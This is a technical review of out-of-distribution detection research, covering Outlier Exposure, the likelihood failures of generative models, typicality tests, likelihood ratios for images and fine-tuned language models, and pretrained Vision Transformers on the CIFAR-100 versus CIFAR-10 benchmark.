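The averages don't show a weakness of OE, which is that it generally helped most when the outliers looked very different from the training data. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, AUROC rose from 64.7% to 95.7% on random noise but only from 75.4% to 75.7% on CIFAR-10 images. The Places365 classifier hardly improved on 69 scene types missing from its training data (61.5% to 63.1%). The CIFAR-10 classifier was an exception, rising from 87.9% to 93.3% with CIFAR-100 images as the test outliers.

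Researchers can no longer repeat the CIFAR experiments exactly without using 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset its creators withdrew in 2020 because it contained offensive labels and pictures. The creators also asked researchers to delete their copies. The withdrawal probably matters little for the method, since Hendrycks and colleagues found that 50,000 of the pictures worked almost as well as their usual sample. It matters more for comparisons between papers, because later papers use other outliers, and a difference in results may come from that choice.

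### What makes a useful set of outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried outliers that were easier to produce. When they used training pictures with added noise, the network quickly memorized the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outliers. Pictures from a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that learns to detect its fakes, helped only slightly. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 88.1% with plain MSP, 89.6% after training with GAN pictures, and 97.2% after further fine-tuning with real pictures as outliers.

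The variety of the outliers mattered more than the size of the outlier dataset. A CIFAR-10 classifier exposed to outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes scored 78.5% on a precision-based measure. The score rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and adding further classes barely helped. Exposing a CIFAR-100 classifier to the ten classes of CIFAR-10 hardly improved on MSP.

The outliers also need to be similar enough to the normal data. If every outlier text has odd formatting, for instance, a network can minimize the extra loss term just by detecting the formatting. Hendrycks and colleagues got much better results on text after processing the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the normal data. But giving more weight to difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest anomalies while making detection of plain noise slightly worse, so no single kind of outlier seems to be enough.

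### General novelty or familiar outliers?

The central dispute is whether OE teaches a network to recognize unusual inputs in general or only inputs like its training outliers. In the original paper, the best evidence for the general view comes from the house-number classifier. Training it with natural pictures as outliers cut its false alarm rate from 11.4% to 0.3% on a test with emojis and other icons. But the test was fairly easy, since MSP already had an AUROC of 96.4%. House numbers are also such a narrow category that a network could learn what digits look like and reject everything else. There is no comparably simple rule for a classifier with 100 classes of animals, plants and objects.

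In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), from the University of Hong Kong and Oxford, tested OE on both small and large datasets. They ran methods from out-of-distribution detection and from open-set recognition, a neighbouring field, on both fields' tests. Researchers in open-set recognition usually hold back some classes of a dataset and test whether a classifier trained on the rest can recognize them as new.

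On the standard OOD tests for CIFAR-10, OE raised average AUROC from 93.4% to 98.6% with MSP as the score. It also helped with held-back CIFAR-10 classes, raising AUROC from 91.8% to 96.3%, but AUROC fell slightly on held-back Tiny ImageNet classes, from 79.8% to 78.7%.

For the larger tests, Wang and colleagues used ImageNet and three datasets that sort birds, cars and aircraft into narrow categories. Each dataset had an easier and a harder group of new classes. The outliers came from two sources, a set of photographs of places and YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million web photographs. The table shows AUROC for the easier and harder new classes, with the largest logit as the score.

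| New classes of | Ordinary training | OE with places | OE with YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 80.3% / 75.1% | 82.4% / 75.6% | 79.4% / 72.6% |
| Birds | 88.3% / 79.3% | 79.2% / 73.8% | 75.2% / 70.3% |
| Cars | 94.0% / 82.2% | 91.0% / 78.7% | 84.0% / 71.3% |
| Aircraft | 90.7% / 82.6% | 88.4% / 79.2% | 74.2% / 66.6% |

On ImageNet, Outlier Exposure with places did slightly better than ordinary training, but it did worse on every other test. The larger and more varied collection did worse on every test, including by 16 points on the easier aircraft, so variety alone can't be enough.

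Wang and colleagues attribute the success on small tests largely to the training outliers lying close to the test outliers inside the network. For large datasets, it is hard to find outliers that cover the range of possible shifts. The poor results with YFCC15M may also have another cause. A collection of that size presumably includes many birds, cars and aircraft, and OE would train the network to be uncertain about them, including some that belong to its own classes. Either way, a developer can't count on a large, miscellaneous set of outliers to work.

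### The cost in accuracy under shift

Even when OE improves detection, it can make a classifier worse at its main task. Li and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with OE, using a newer set of outliers. OE improved detection on most datasets of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from natural photographs. They also tested both networks on pictures of CIFAR-10 classes that came from other sources or were blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted. OE reduced accuracy on these by over 10%.

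OE must have changed which class the network ranked first, because lower confidence alone would not explain the drop. A classifier that gives "cat" 40% and every other class less still labels the picture correctly. A blurred cat may resemble the outliers closely enough that the network treats it as an outlier and gives a nearly uniform prediction. The classes would then be almost tied, and small differences would decide the label.

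Li and colleagues also found a significant loss of accuracy on normal pictures, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had reported a tiny change for fine-tuning and an improvement for training from scratch. The two groups used different outliers and training settings, so this loss may be avoidable. The original paper did not report accuracy under covariate shift, so Outlier Exposure may have reduced that accuracy from the beginning.

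One of the original results on text supports the same point. Hendrycks and colleagues counted reviews from another film website as outliers for the film-review classifier, and OE raised AUROC on them from 54.3% to 85.9%. These reviews are also positive or negative, so the classifier could label many of them correctly, yet a detector that does better on this test rejects more of them.

An obvious alternative is to train the classifier with an extra class for "other". Li and colleagues trained a network on two classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". When they tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes, it classified bottles and cans as "other", since they resemble cups, but it could not accurately classify hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

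This shows clearly how an "other" class can fail, but the test is harsh, because anyone would use far more than two classes of outliers in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues had also tried an extra class, with OE's much more varied outliers, and found it less competitive than pushing predictions towards the uniform distribution. Li and colleagues think neither approach solves the underlying problem, because the features that reveal one kind of outlier often don't reveal another.

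### How few outliers are enough

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) give the strongest evidence that OE does more than memorize its outliers in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*. They treated one class, such as one kind of object from ImageNet, as normal and pictures of all the other classes as anomalies. An ordinary classifier, trained to separate normal pictures from just 256 random outliers, beat the best earlier methods on ImageNet. With one well-chosen outlier, AUROC was 79.3%.

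A network that had only learned to recognize those few outliers would miss most of the anomalies in the test, so this network must have learned something broader about the normal class, or about how other pictures differ from it. Other researchers have reported similar gains from using a few outliers with large pretrained transformers.

The result for a single outlier calls for some caution because a developer has to know which picture to choose. The training outliers and the test anomalies were also both natural photographs, so the result fits the overlap explanation of Wang and colleagues. Liznerski and colleagues report limits that support this explanation. Their methods needed more outliers to reach top performance when many classes counted as normal. Random photographs were not very informative for finding defects in manufactured parts, because a scratched screw looks much more like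 a good screw than like a random photograph.

They also compared ordinary classifiers with a one-class detector that can learn from outliers. It maps each input to a point and treats the squared distance d² from the origin as the degree of abnormality. The probability of being normal is exp(−d²), so an outlier adds −log(1 − exp(−d²)) to the loss. This is 2.35 for an outlier near the origin, with d² = 0.1, and 0.05 for one with d² = 3. Training therefore gathers normal inputs around the origin and pushes outliers away in any direction. This detector did better than a classifier when there were fewer than 32 outliers or when the outliers were uninformative. A classifier draws a boundary between normal inputs and outliers, and may place it badly if the outliers all lie on one side.

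Pretraining may remove the need to train on outliers for some tests. Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, to judge whether a picture better matched "a photo of a" followed by the name of the normal class, or "a photo of something". This set new records on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without further training. However, CLIP's pretraining data probably included pictures of most of the "anomalies". Liznerski and colleagues acknowledge this but cite evidence from CLIP's developers that removing overlapping data reduced performance only slightly on average.

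### Outliers for text models

The original OE paper had already applied the idea to language models, which predict the next word or character rather than a class for the whole text. Hendrycks and colleagues trained the models to give every possible next word or character the same probability when the text was an outlier. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the outliers, the false alarm rate fell from 48.5% to 1.0% for a word-based model, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% for a character-based one.

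*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) detects unusual inputs to models that summarize or translate text. These models produce an embedding for each token (a word or part of a word). Earlier detectors averaged the embeddings before computing a Mahalanobis distance, but averaging can erase the difference between normal and unusual texts. For example, if normal texts have two token embeddings at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and unusual texts have two at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both averages are (0, 0).

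AP-OOD replaces the plain average with several weighted averages and learns which tokens to give more weight. It measures how far a text's weighted averages are from those of the training data. With equal weights and enough averages, this distance becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

Hofmann and colleagues tested it on a model that summarizes BBC news articles. The unusual inputs were articles from other publishers, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. AP-OOD reduced average FPR95 from 27.8%, the result for the best earlier method they compared, to 4.7%. On CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, it fell from 74.2% to 12.9%. For English-to-French translation, the best average was still 70.4%, down from 77.1%.

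Those results involved no outliers. When outliers are available, AP-OOD adds the same loss as the one-class detector of Liznerski and colleagues, pushing outlier texts to a large distance. Hofmann and colleagues used up to 10,000 outlier texts from C4, a large collection of web pages, for summarization, and texts from a web collection of translations for the other task. In their summarization tests, AUROC rose as they added outliers, and AP-OOD beat three other methods that learn from outliers at every number they tried.

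The idea of OE has therefore carried over to newer text models more clearly than its original formula has. AP-OOD uses a large general collection to stand in for unknown inputs, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, but it trains a separate detector and leaves the language model unchanged. This should avoid the loss of accuracy that Li and colleagues found, because the model's answers stay the same.

Developers can also have a language model write the unusual examples, as some do when they train safety classifiers on synthetic harmful text. This makes it easy to cover chosen topics and styles. But the experiments with noise and GAN pictures suggest that a detector may learn to recognize machine-written text and miss the same content when a person writes it.

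Hofmann and colleagues call the choice of outliers crucial because it shapes the boundary between normal and unusual inputs, and that boundary may be wrong for later inputs. They expect the choice to be harder for large language models, partly because the training data are broad and often proprietary. After several stages of training, it is also unclear which data should count as normal.

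## Generative models that rated the wrong images as more likely

Outlier Exposure depends on a choice of outliers. A generative model learns the probability distribution of the training data, so a detector could flag any input to which the model assigns a low probability, without needing outliers or class labels. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994. For years nobody could model data as complex as photographs well enough, but by 2018 several kinds of neural network seemed to manage it.

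### House numbers rated above the training data

These models give each picture x a likelihood p(x), which is strictly a probability density. Researchers usually report it in bits per dimension:

BPD(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D

D is the number of values in an image, which for CIFAR-10 is 32 × 32 pixels × 3 colour channels = 3,072. A lower BPD means a higher likelihood.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the proposal mainly on Glow, a type of model called a normalizing flow. A flow converts the picture into a vector z = f(x) through reversible steps and computes

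log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log density of z under a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension (BPD) on CIFAR-10 test pictures and 2.389 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Lower BPD means higher likelihood, so the model assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood by 1.075 × 3,072 ≈ 3,300 bits per picture, a factor of about 2^3,300. Another Glow model, trained on pictures of clothing, averaged 2.958 BPD on clothing and 1.833 on handwritten digits.

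The same reversal occurred with PixelCNN, which predicts a picture one pixel at a time, and with a variational autoencoder, which compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs it. Averaging five Glow models didn't remove it. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 pictures as more likely than house numbers. Other groups reported similar failures around the same time, including Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed Outlier Exposure as a remedy.

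### Simple pictures and local patterns

The plainest explanation is that simple pictures get high likelihoods whatever they show. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compared a dozen datasets under models trained on CIFAR-10. With a version of PixelCNN, the average bits per dimension (lower means more likely) was 0.25 for pictures of a single colour, 1.19 for house numbers, 2.21 for CIFAR-10's own test pictures and 8.22 for random noise. They also averaged the pixels of noise pictures over larger and larger blocks, until each picture was a single colour. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew, although the pictures never resembled the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

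Serrà and colleagues then compressed the images with formats such as PNG. For the CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was −0.9 or stronger. PNG file size alone had an AUROC of 7.7% for detecting house numbers, and Glow's likelihood had 8.3%, so Glow was hardly more useful than file size on this test. Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because Glow's likelihood detected random noise perfectly and a reversed score would miss all of it.

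Nalisnick and colleagues had given a related explanation in terms of variance. Suppose a model is a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a constant, the log density of a point x is −x²/2, so data with variance 1 average −0.5, while data with the same mean and a variance of 0.25 average −0.125. The narrower data come from the wrong distribution and still get the higher likelihood. House numbers have roughly the same mean pixel values as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance in all three colours. For a simplified Glow model with a constant volume term, they derived that this smaller variance should produce the reversal whatever the model's trained parameters. The derivation uses a crude approximation, but it also correctly predicted that moving pixel values towards mid-grey would raise the likelihood.

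The architecture also matters. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows mostly learn how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, which is much the same in any photograph. Detection improved when they changed the coupling layers, where some values determine how the flow transforms the others, to favour the picture's content over local detail. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they intervened on the supposed cause. But coupling layers can't be the whole explanation, since PixelCNN has none and shows the same reversal.

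### Typical sets

There may also be nothing wrong with the model. A small enough region can have a very high density and still contain almost none of the probability.

A Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, centred on a plain grey picture, has its highest density at the centre. If each value is measured in standard deviations from grey, a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squares that each average 1. That sum is close to 3,072, so the distance is close to √3,072 ≈ 55, and almost every sample lies between 53 and 58. The density at the plain grey picture is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at a typical sample, yet anyone drawing from this distribution would only ever see coloured static.

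The shell at a distance of about 55 is this distribution's typical set. More generally, a distribution's typical set contains the inputs whose −log p(x) is close to the average value, which is the entropy. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suspected that house numbers, like the grey picture, have a high likelihood but lie outside the typical set, because a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like house numbers.

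They turned this into a test that flags inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as too low. For a batch of M inputs, it computes

ε̂ = | (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H |

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. The test flags the batch if ε̂ exceeds a threshold set on held-out normal data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of house-number batches when M was 2 and all of them when M was 10, with a false alarm rate of about 1%.

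But a monitor usually has to test one input at a time, and ten consecutive inputs may not be of the same kind. Serrà and colleagues tried essentially the same test on single pictures. Its AUROC was 84.5% for house numbers but 45.8% for celebrity faces, which is worse than guessing. Larger batches don't always help either. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, Nalisnick and colleagues' test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150. When they trained Glow on faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR pictures and faces overlapped so closely that no threshold could have separated them.

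Typicality also depends on what one measures. Li and colleagues point out that one could judge samples from the Gaussian by the average of their coordinates instead of their distance from the centre. That average is close to 0 for nearly every sample, so the centre looks typical. A point with every coordinate equal to 1 lies at the typical distance, but its average is 1, far from the average of nearly every sample.

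It remains unclear how much of the reversal typicality explains. If it were the main cause, even a perfect model would show the reversal. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) considers the alternative that the models' densities are inaccurate far from the training data. Some energy-based models give these outliers lower likelihoods, but their densities for OOD inputs can be inaccurate too. Typicality has still remained useful in practice. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) reports superior results on various benchmarks for a later version, which uses the gradient of the log-likelihood. In the Gaussian example, the length of that gradient is the distance from the centre, so the method works on single inputs.

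### Dividing out the background

The main repair is to compare two likelihoods. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat an input as a background part, such as the black area around a digit, and a semantic part, such as the digit. They train one model on the normal data and a background model on a damaged copy of it, in which they replace each pixel value or letter at random, typically with a probability of 10% to 20%. The damage destroys the meaningful structure but leaves the general statistics mostly intact. The score is

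LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p_background(x)

and a low value means an unusual input.

Suppose the main model needs 1,000 bits to encode the background of a shirt picture and 1,500 for the shirt, while the background model needs 1,000 and 2,000. For a picture of a handwritten digit, the main model needs 500 bits for the background and 1,400 for the digit, while the background model needs 500 and 1,450. The digit picture looks more normal by likelihood alone, because the main model encodes it in 1,900 bits, against 2,500 for the shirt picture. The likelihood ratio cancels the background and leaves a difference of 500 bits for the shirt and 50 for the digit, so it correctly ranks the shirt as more normal.

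The ratio raised AUROC from 8.9% to 99.4% with clothing as the normal data and digits as the OOD data, and from 9.5% to 93.0% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the OOD data.

Ren and colleagues had started from the more practical problem of identifying bacteria from fragments of DNA. They reported that 60% to 80% of sequences belong to unidentified bacteria, so a classifier of known bacteria often has no right answer to give. They trained on ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested on 60 classes discovered after 2016, using fragments of 250 letters. Here the background is the share of the letters G and C, which strongly affects the likelihood but is a poor guide to whether a class is new. The likelihood ratio raised AUROC from 62.6% to 75.5%, ahead of MSP (63.4%) and an ensemble of 20 classifiers (69.5%). Despite this gain, a laboratory would still get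 many wrong decisions from such a detector.

Serrà and colleagues used a compression program as the background model, so they needed no second neural network. They subtracted the compressed size from −log₂ p(x). With Glow, this raised AUROC from 8.3% to 95.0% for house numbers but only from 58.2% to 73.6% for CIFAR-100. Plain MSP had already reached 87.9% on CIFAR-100, so the correction fixed the failure on house numbers but did not make generative models the better choice for near-OOD images.

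### Why a better model can be a worse detector

A ratio is also the best choice in theory. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if p_in is the distribution of normal inputs and p_out that of unusual ones, the best possible score is p_out(x)/p_in(x). Using p_in alone amounts to assuming that p_out is uniform, so that an unusual input is equally likely to be any arrangement of pixels. Nearly all such arrangements look like static. This fits the results of Serrà and colleagues, where uniform noise was the only test set that raw likelihood detected perfectly.

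Improving the model of the normal data doesn't necessarily improve detection. Li and colleagues show this with normal data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The detector uses the likelihood under a third Gaussian, also with variance 1, whose mean μ can be adjusted. Setting μ = 0 models the normal data most accurately and gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving μ far to the left makes the model fit the normal data very badly, but it raises AUROC to its maximum of 92.1%, because points farther to the right then get lower likelihoods.

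This example is slightly unfair to density models, because the trick works only if you know that the OOD data lie on the right. If they lay at −2, the same detector would score 7.9%, while μ = 0 would still give 85.5%. But the example still shows that fitting the normal data and detecting OOD data are different objectives.

Li and colleagues found the same conflict in trained networks. They fitted Gaussians to the embeddings of ImageNet pictures, as the Mahalanobis method does. They then gradually replaced the fitted covariance with one that treats all directions alike. As the fit got worse, detection of new classes steadily improved. They also trained flows of various sizes on faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 pictures. The flows with the worst fit detected poorly, but beyond a certain point a better fit made detection worse.

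Newer architectures haven't removed the problem. A diffusion model generates pictures by learning to remove noise, and the size of its errors gives an approximate bound on the likelihood. Li and colleagues used this bound as an out-of-distribution score for the Diffusion Transformer, a model trained on ImageNet. The score worked reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist but failed badly on pictures of textures. The model could often accurately reconstruct noisy textures it had never trained on, presumably because it had learned local patterns that textures share with other photographs.

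### Fine-tuned language models

For text, a suitable background model often exists already. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, start from a language model that someone has fine-tuned on a particular kind of text, such as legal documents. Their score is

S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

and a high value means an unusual input. Each likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to successive words, so the method requires no further training.

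The pretrained model is a good background model because it has already learned grammar, common words and general facts from a wide range of text. Fine-tuning starts from the same network and mainly adds what is particular to the new domain, so the ratio cancels most of what the two models share. The pretrained model is also a reasonable choice for p_out, because unusual inputs to a legal assistant, for example, are likely to be ordinary text about other subjects and almost never random letters.

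Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio with Llama 2 and Mistral models. With newsgroup posts as the normal data and sentences from film reviews as the OOD data, the likelihood from the smaller Llama model had an AUROC of 0.8%, and the ratio had 100%. The 0.8% probably reflects length more than content. Each additional word multiplies the likelihood by a number below one, so short sentences get higher likelihoods. The ratio also largely cancels this effect.

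The near-OOD tests used requests to digital assistants. After Zhang and colleagues held back questions about the weather and restaurant bookings, the ratio raised AUROC on the remaining task from 91.2% to 99.3%. On a harder dataset with 150 kinds of request, it raised AUROC from 82.1% to 91.7%. That result beat the other methods that work without labels, but a method that used the labels of the normal requests reached 98.2%.

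Very short questions contain little text for computing the ratio, so Zhang and colleagues also had the fine-tuned model generate an answer and scored the question and answer together. When a Llama model fine-tuned on mathematics problems was asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States, its output calculated that 60% of 50 states is 30 and concluded that there are 30 plants. Such an answer shows much more clearly than the question that the model is outside its domain, and including the answer in the score consistently improved detection for some kinds of short question.

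The likelihood ratio is thus used with language models in the same form, apart from the sign and the logarithm, and the background model is now easier to obtain. Raw likelihood is also still used, in the form of perplexity, as one part of Feng and colleagues' safety monitor. Computing the ratio requires the word probabilities of both models, and it works best when fine-tuning has a narrow subject. A high ratio would be much harder to interpret for a general assistant fine-tuned on conversations about almost everything.

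## CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10: a hard test that pretraining made easy

The likelihood ratio for language models relies on a network pretrained on a wide range of text. Pretraining also changed OOD detection for images, most visibly on a small test in which a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 has to tell CIFAR-100's test pictures from CIFAR-10's. Each dataset has 10,000 test pictures. CIFAR-100's classes include mammals, fish, flowers, household devices and vehicles, and CIFAR-10's are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

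The two datasets share no classes, but some of their classes are very similar. *OODformer* (Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. A detector should accept the pickup truck and reject the truck, although the two share most of their visible features.

For years, methods that did well on easier tests made little or no progress on this one. In a comparison by Koner and colleagues, the baseline for a CIFAR-100 classifier had an AUROC of 78.9% on house numbers, and the best earlier method had 98.2%. On CIFAR-10 pictures, the baseline scored 78.0% and that same method only 78.3%. Outlier Exposure fell slightly below the baseline, and the Mahalanobis distance scored only 55.3%. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) cites about 85% as the best earlier result, from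 a hybrid of a classifier and a density model. When CIFAR-10 was the normal data and CIFAR-100 the outliers, earlier methods mostly scored around 90%, probably because an outlier had only ten classes it could resemble instead of a hundred.

### Pretraining before 2021

In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) responded to a claim that pretraining speeds up training but doesn't produce better image models. They agreed that it often leaves accuracy unchanged, but looked for benefits elsewhere, including OOD detection. They pretrained a network on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100 and used plain MSP as the score. Pretraining raised average AUROC over eight kinds of outlier from 69.4% to 83.1%.

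About 86% of that gain came from detecting two kinds of random noise. On one of them, AUROC rose from 48.8% to 96.5%. On CIFAR-10 images, AUROC went from 75.5% to 75.3%, so in 2019 pretraining did not help on the hard test, at least with a fairly small network and shrunken images.

The results for text were more impressive. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to judge whether a film review is positive or negative, then gave them text from five other sources, such as newsgroup posts and picture captions. They again used MSP as the score. The older models included a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and networks built on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. The newer ones included BERT and RoBERTa, transformers pretrained to fill in missing words.

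The best of the older models had an average AUROC of 72.5%, and the larger version of BERT had 88.4%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the outliers, the false alarm rate fell from 63.1% to 30.5%. The bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 17% on the newsgroup posts, so it was usually more confident about posts on motorcycles and computer hardware than about film reviews.

The amount of pretraining data can't explain the difference, since GloVe learned from roughly 840 billion tokens and BERT from about 3 billion, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. One likely reason is that GloVe supplies only vectors for single words, while BERT's pretraining covers the whole network that processes words in context. Most of these outliers were quite unlike film reviews, so the results didn't show whether pretraining would help with near-OOD inputs.

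### The result with a Vision Transformer

Fort and colleagues, at Stanford and Google Research, used the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into small patches and combines information from all of them through attention. Its developers had pretrained it on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with about 21,000 classes. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned the entire network on CIFAR-100 and computed two existing scores, MSP and the Mahalanobis distance on the last embedding.

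With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, their best version reached an AUROC of 96.2% with the Mahalanobis distance and 92.1% with MSP. With a better network, even MSP, the oldest and simplest score in the field, was well ahead of the previous record. Koner and colleagues reported 96.1% in the same year, also with a pretrained Vision Transformer and a Mahalanobis distance.

An AUROC of 96% can still mean many false alarms. To catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, the detector of Fort and colleagues had to flag 18.7% of the normal ones, or 37.7% when it used MSP. That is far too many for a system in which outliers are rare.

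Some of the detector's errors came from errors in the data. The CIFAR-10 pictures it rated most normal included a fox labelled as a cat, a kangaroo labelled as a deer, and vans from the automobile class that closely resembled buses in CIFAR-100. Fort and colleagues argue that this overlap limits how well any model can do.

They also took the test themselves. In three sessions totaling 3,780 pictures, the person taking the test looked at 20 pictures at a time and clicked on those that belonged to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The average AUROC was 95.9%, so the network appears to do as well as a person.

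That comparison favors the network, because the person could only click or not click. The person's AUROC is therefore the average of the share of CIFAR-10 pictures they clicked and the share of CIFAR-100 pictures they left alone. At 96%, the person was wrong about roughly one picture in 25. The network's equivalent figure, at the threshold that catches 95% of the outliers, is (95% + 81.3%) / 2 ≈ 88%, though another threshold might do a little better.

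The person also had an easier task, with only ten classes to remember. A fairer comparison is with a network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which had an AUROC of 98.5% on CIFAR-100 pictures and an equivalent figure of 94%. The network came close to human performance but did not match it, and Fort and colleagues do not claim that their human result is the best a person could do.

### How much of the gain came from pretraining

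If pretraining alone produced the improvement, other networks pretrained on the same pictures should show it too. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned several of them on CIFAR-100. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-100 and AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Pretrained network | Accuracy | Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ResNet (BiT-M R50x1) | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| Larger ResNet (BiT-M R101x3) | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
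| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Vision Transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Vision Transformer, fine-tuned for fewer steps | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Vision Transformer, pretrained without labels (DINO) | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% |
| ResNet and Vision Transformer combined | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |

The smaller ResNet, a conventional image network, did not reach the earlier record of 85%. The larger one did, but it scored more than five points below the Vision Transformer despite being slightly more accurate on the normal classes, so that accuracy doesn't explain the gap. Müller and Hein later found that uneven embedding lengths spoil the Mahalanobis distance, but this doesn't explain all of the gap either, because the gap is even wider with MSP.

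Koner and colleagues credit attention, which lets a network relate distant parts of a picture to each other. MLP-Mixer does almost as well without attention, which counts against attention itself being the cause. But MLP-Mixer also combines information from patches across the whole picture, so global context may still explain the results.

Labels also helped. DINO, which has the same architecture as the Vision Transformer but learned from pictures without labels, had an AUROC of 88.8%. Fort and colleagues compared it with a version trained with labels, which they fine-tuned for fewer steps to lower its accuracy to about DINO's level. That version still scored 93.1%.

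The comparison lacks a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100 from scratch. Koner and colleagues consider pretraining on large datasets necessary for most uses of transformers, so such a network would probably do badly. With the same pretraining images, AUROC in the table ranges from 82% to 96%, depending on the architecture, network size and use of labels.

### Adding a few outliers, or only their names

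Fort and colleagues then gave the detector a few examples of the outliers. They kept the fine-tuned network fixed and trained a new final layer on its embeddings, with 110 outputs: the 100 normal classes and the ten outlier classes. The score is the total probability of the normal classes:

p(in | x) = Σ_{c normal} p(c | x)

If the layer gives a picture 30% for pickup truck, 10% for bus, 5% for all other normal classes together and 55% for truck, the score is 45%, the total for the normal classes. Fort and colleagues had very few outlier examples, so they repeated them during training until the classes were roughly balanced.

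With one labelled picture per outlier class, ten pictures in all, AUROC rose to 98.7%. It reached 99.46% with ten per class and 99.67% with 100. On a network not fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the same procedure reached only 88.7% with one picture per class and 95.7% with ten.

They call this few-shot outlier exposure, but the original method keeps its training outliers separate from the test outliers, while here both come from the same ten classes. The experiment shows that the embeddings already separate those classes well enough for a simple layer to find the boundary from very few examples. It didn't test how the detector would handle outliers from any other class.

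The setting is realistic for some uses, such as when a team finds a recurring kind of unwanted input and wants the system to catch it next time. The high scores also cast some doubt on the limit that overlapping classes seemed to set. With a few examples, the detector could apparently separate most of the vans and trucks that had looked ambiguous. It may have learned where the datasets' creators drew the line between their classes, or some difference in how they chose their pictures.

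In another experiment, Fort and colleagues used the names of the outlier classes instead of example pictures. They used CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. They first gave it only the CIFAR-100 class names and applied a softmax to the match scores, which gave an AUROC of 69.5% on CIFAR-10 pictures. When they added the ten CIFAR-10 names and again used the total probability of the normal names as the score, AUROC rose to 94.7%, without any training on either dataset. For pictures of house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

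The gain depends on knowing the names of the outlier classes. When Fort and colleagues instead added the phrase "the opposite of" followed by each CIFAR-100 name, AUROC fell to 61.4%. With the right names, CLIP is classifying pictures into 110 known classes, which it does well. A developer who can list the likely outliers can build an effective filter with little effort, but the problem was originally hard because developers can't list them.

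### A smaller gain on DNA

Fort and colleagues repeated the approach on the benchmark of bacterial DNA fragments, without an equivalent of ImageNet-21k. They pretrained a transformer to fill in missing letters in the unlabelled training sequences and the benchmark's validation data, which contain other unknown bacteria. They then fine-tuned it to classify the ten known classes.

The Mahalanobis distance improved from 64.7% to 77.5% and MSP from 65.8% to 73.5%. The Mahalanobis result was about two points above the best earlier method, the likelihood ratio of Ren, Liu and colleagues, which reached 75.5% on the same benchmark in 2019 without a pretrained transformer. Fort and colleagues present the advance as 66% to 77%, but 66% was the best earlier result only among scores computed from a classifier.

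Even the improved detector wrongly flagged 68% of the known bacteria when set to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Using examples of the unknown bacteria raised AUROC further, to 84.4% with one sequence from each of the 60 unknown classes and 88.5% with 100 from each.

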